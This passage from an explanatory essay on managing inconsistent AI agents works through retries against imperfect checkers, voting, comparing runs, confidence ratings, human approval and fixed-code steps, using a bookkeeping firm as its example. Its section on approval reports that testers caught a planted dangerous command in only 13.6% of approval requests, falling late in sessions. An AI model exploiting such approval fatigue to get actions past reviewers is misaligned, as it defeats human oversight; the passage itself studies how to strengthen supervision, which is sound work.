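When failures are random, the obvious remedy is to check each result automatically and run the agent again if it fails the check. Suppose the firm's checking program accepts 95% of correct results and, by mistake, 20% of wrong ones. If the firm retries until something passes, the share of accepted results that are correct is

share correct = p a / (p a + (1 − p) f)

where p is the agent's success probability, a is the chance that the program accepts a correct result, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time at every task, this is 0.665/0.725, or 92%. More attempts cannot raise that limit, because each new attempt has the same chance of slipping a wrong result past the program.

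The outcome is worse when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent's 70% is an average over 75 easy tasks, at which it succeeds 90% of the time, and 25 hard ones, at which it succeeds 10% of the time:

| Attempt | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 66.5 | 6.0 |
| Second | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| Third | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| All later attempts | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Total | 81.9 | 18.1 |

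Nearly all the tasks that remain after two attempts are hard, so from the third attempt on the program lets through more wrong results than correct ones. If a wrong entry costs the firm as much as a correct one saves, the firm should stop after two attempts and give the remaining 14 tasks to a person. If a wrong entry costs three times what a correct one saves, the firm should stop after one attempt.

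Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in models that write programs. They accepted the first program that passed a standard set of tests, then used a stricter set to check whether it was correct. Even if attempts cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it was sometimes zero. The models were older ones, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, so the exact numbers may have changed, but the same arithmetic still applies. The effect stops being a problem only with a checker that never accepts a wrong result, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

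Retrying also requires a way to undo the failed attempt. The firm can restore its accounts from a backup, but it cannot unsend an email to Harlow Design.

### Voting and comparing runs

If the firm has no checking program, it can run the agent several times and take the most common result. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, a majority of three runs is correct 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, even if all the wrong runs agree. This takes three or five times as much computing. But if the agent succeeds at a task only 40% of the time and its wrong runs agree, voting among three runs lowers its success rate to 35%.

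The most common answer can be wrong. Swoopes and colleagues showed their participants ten answers to a puzzle in which Keira and Clarissa each have a brother. Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother, but eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) documents many mathematics problems for which a model produces the correct answer so rarely that a vote would discard it.

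Comparing runs may be more useful than voting. If the firm runs the unpredictable agent twice on separate copies of the accounts, exactly one run fails in 9.5% of tasks and both fail in 0.25%. Staff then need to check only the ten or so tasks in 100 where the runs disagree. At three minutes each, that is less work than the predictable agent gives them. Random failures are easier to catch this way than systematic ones, because two runs of the predictable agent would make the same mistake on a foreign invoice and agree.

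Comparing runs works only if the failures are independent and software can tell whether two results match. Software can easily compare two invoices, but two good letters to the same customer can be worded differently. Most real agents also have both random failures and failures that repeat across runs. Only about a third of GPT-5.5's failures on GAIA were random, so comparing its runs would miss many of the others.

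### Asking the agent or a person

The firm can easily ask an agent how confident it is, but most agents' ratings separate successful runs from failed ones too poorly to show which results to trust. If the ratings were more reliable, the firm could accept results with high ratings, check the middling ones and do the rest by hand.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a safer arrangement. The paper draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or on trial, and a survey of the developers of 86 such systems. In some teams, a second model rates each response, and experts receive the low-rated ones and a random sample of the high-rated ones. The sample lets experts find errors in responses that the second model rated highly.

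Another remedy is to have a person approve each of the agent's actions in advance. This slows the work, and people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully.

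An Anthropic experiment gives stronger evidence. According to the software vendor Hyrax, the company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and testers caught it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was promoting that classifier, so an independent replication would be valuable, but the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. The bookkeeping firm might require it only for deletions and for payments to new accounts.

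Experienced users of Claude Code let it work longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting helps only if the user notices the problem before the agent does something irreversible.

### Fixed code for steps that must not vary

The most dependable remedy is to have ordinary software handle a step instead of the model. Software could copy the date and company name from each request into the accounting form, leaving the agent to choose only the expense category or account. That would have prevented both the wrong invoice date and the customer record for Dana Harlow. Deterministic inference would not have the same effect, because each invoice is a new input.

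Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 built their agents around a fixed sequence of steps. One agent prepares requests for medical insurers to approve treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The model can choose how to proceed only within each step. Other teams let an agent read from live systems but not change them, or required its changes to be tested first in an isolated copy of the system.

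All this takes engineering work and makes the agent less flexible. A program that expects the date in a certain place will fail on an invoice with an unusual layout that the agent might have handled. Closed-off environments need maintenance too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone has to configure each new capability before the agent can use it there.

### When variation is useful

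A user who can recognise a good result, such as a programmer with thorough tests, may want more variation. If the firm needs a slogan, it can ask for ten and keep the best, which only helps if they differ. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a writing assistant that is less useful because it produces the same story every time. They also suggest that agents could try different strategies during development and then follow one fixed plan in use. This is only an idea so far, but it would suit the bookkeeping agent, whose users gain nothing from variety in how it enters invoices.

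### Reviewed and unreviewed work

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a tool whose output somebody reviews doesn't need to be as reliable as an agent that acts alone. For agents that work alone where the stakes are high, they think inconsistency matters until the success rate reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 1,000 tasks a month, an agent would fail about once a month at the lower rate and about once every eight years at the higher one. The threshold is a judgement and would be too strict for many jobs. An agent that files copies of receipts could reasonably work unattended at 95% if someone can easily find a misplaced copy.

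The lower standard for reviewed work also depends on the reviewer. If the firm's reviewer caught only 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, review would raise a 95% success rate to 95.7%. A firm can measure its reviewer's catch rate by planting a few known errors among the invoices and counting how many the reviewer finds.

AI agents have been widely adopted despite their inconsistency. The developers that Pan and colleagues studied named reliability as their main difficulty, yet some of their agents had more than a million daily users. The developers managed this largely by limiting what the agents did alone. About 93% of the surveyed agents served people rather than other software, most often the organisation's own employees, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

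The data come from April to November 2025, and many agents now work alone for longer. Pan and colleagues also studied only agents that had reached users or a trial, so they missed projects that firms abandoned because the agent was too erratic. Their results are good evidence that organisations can get useful work from an inconsistent agent under supervision. They are much weaker evidence that the same agent would be safe unsupervised, particularly in work such as insurance, where a team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed.
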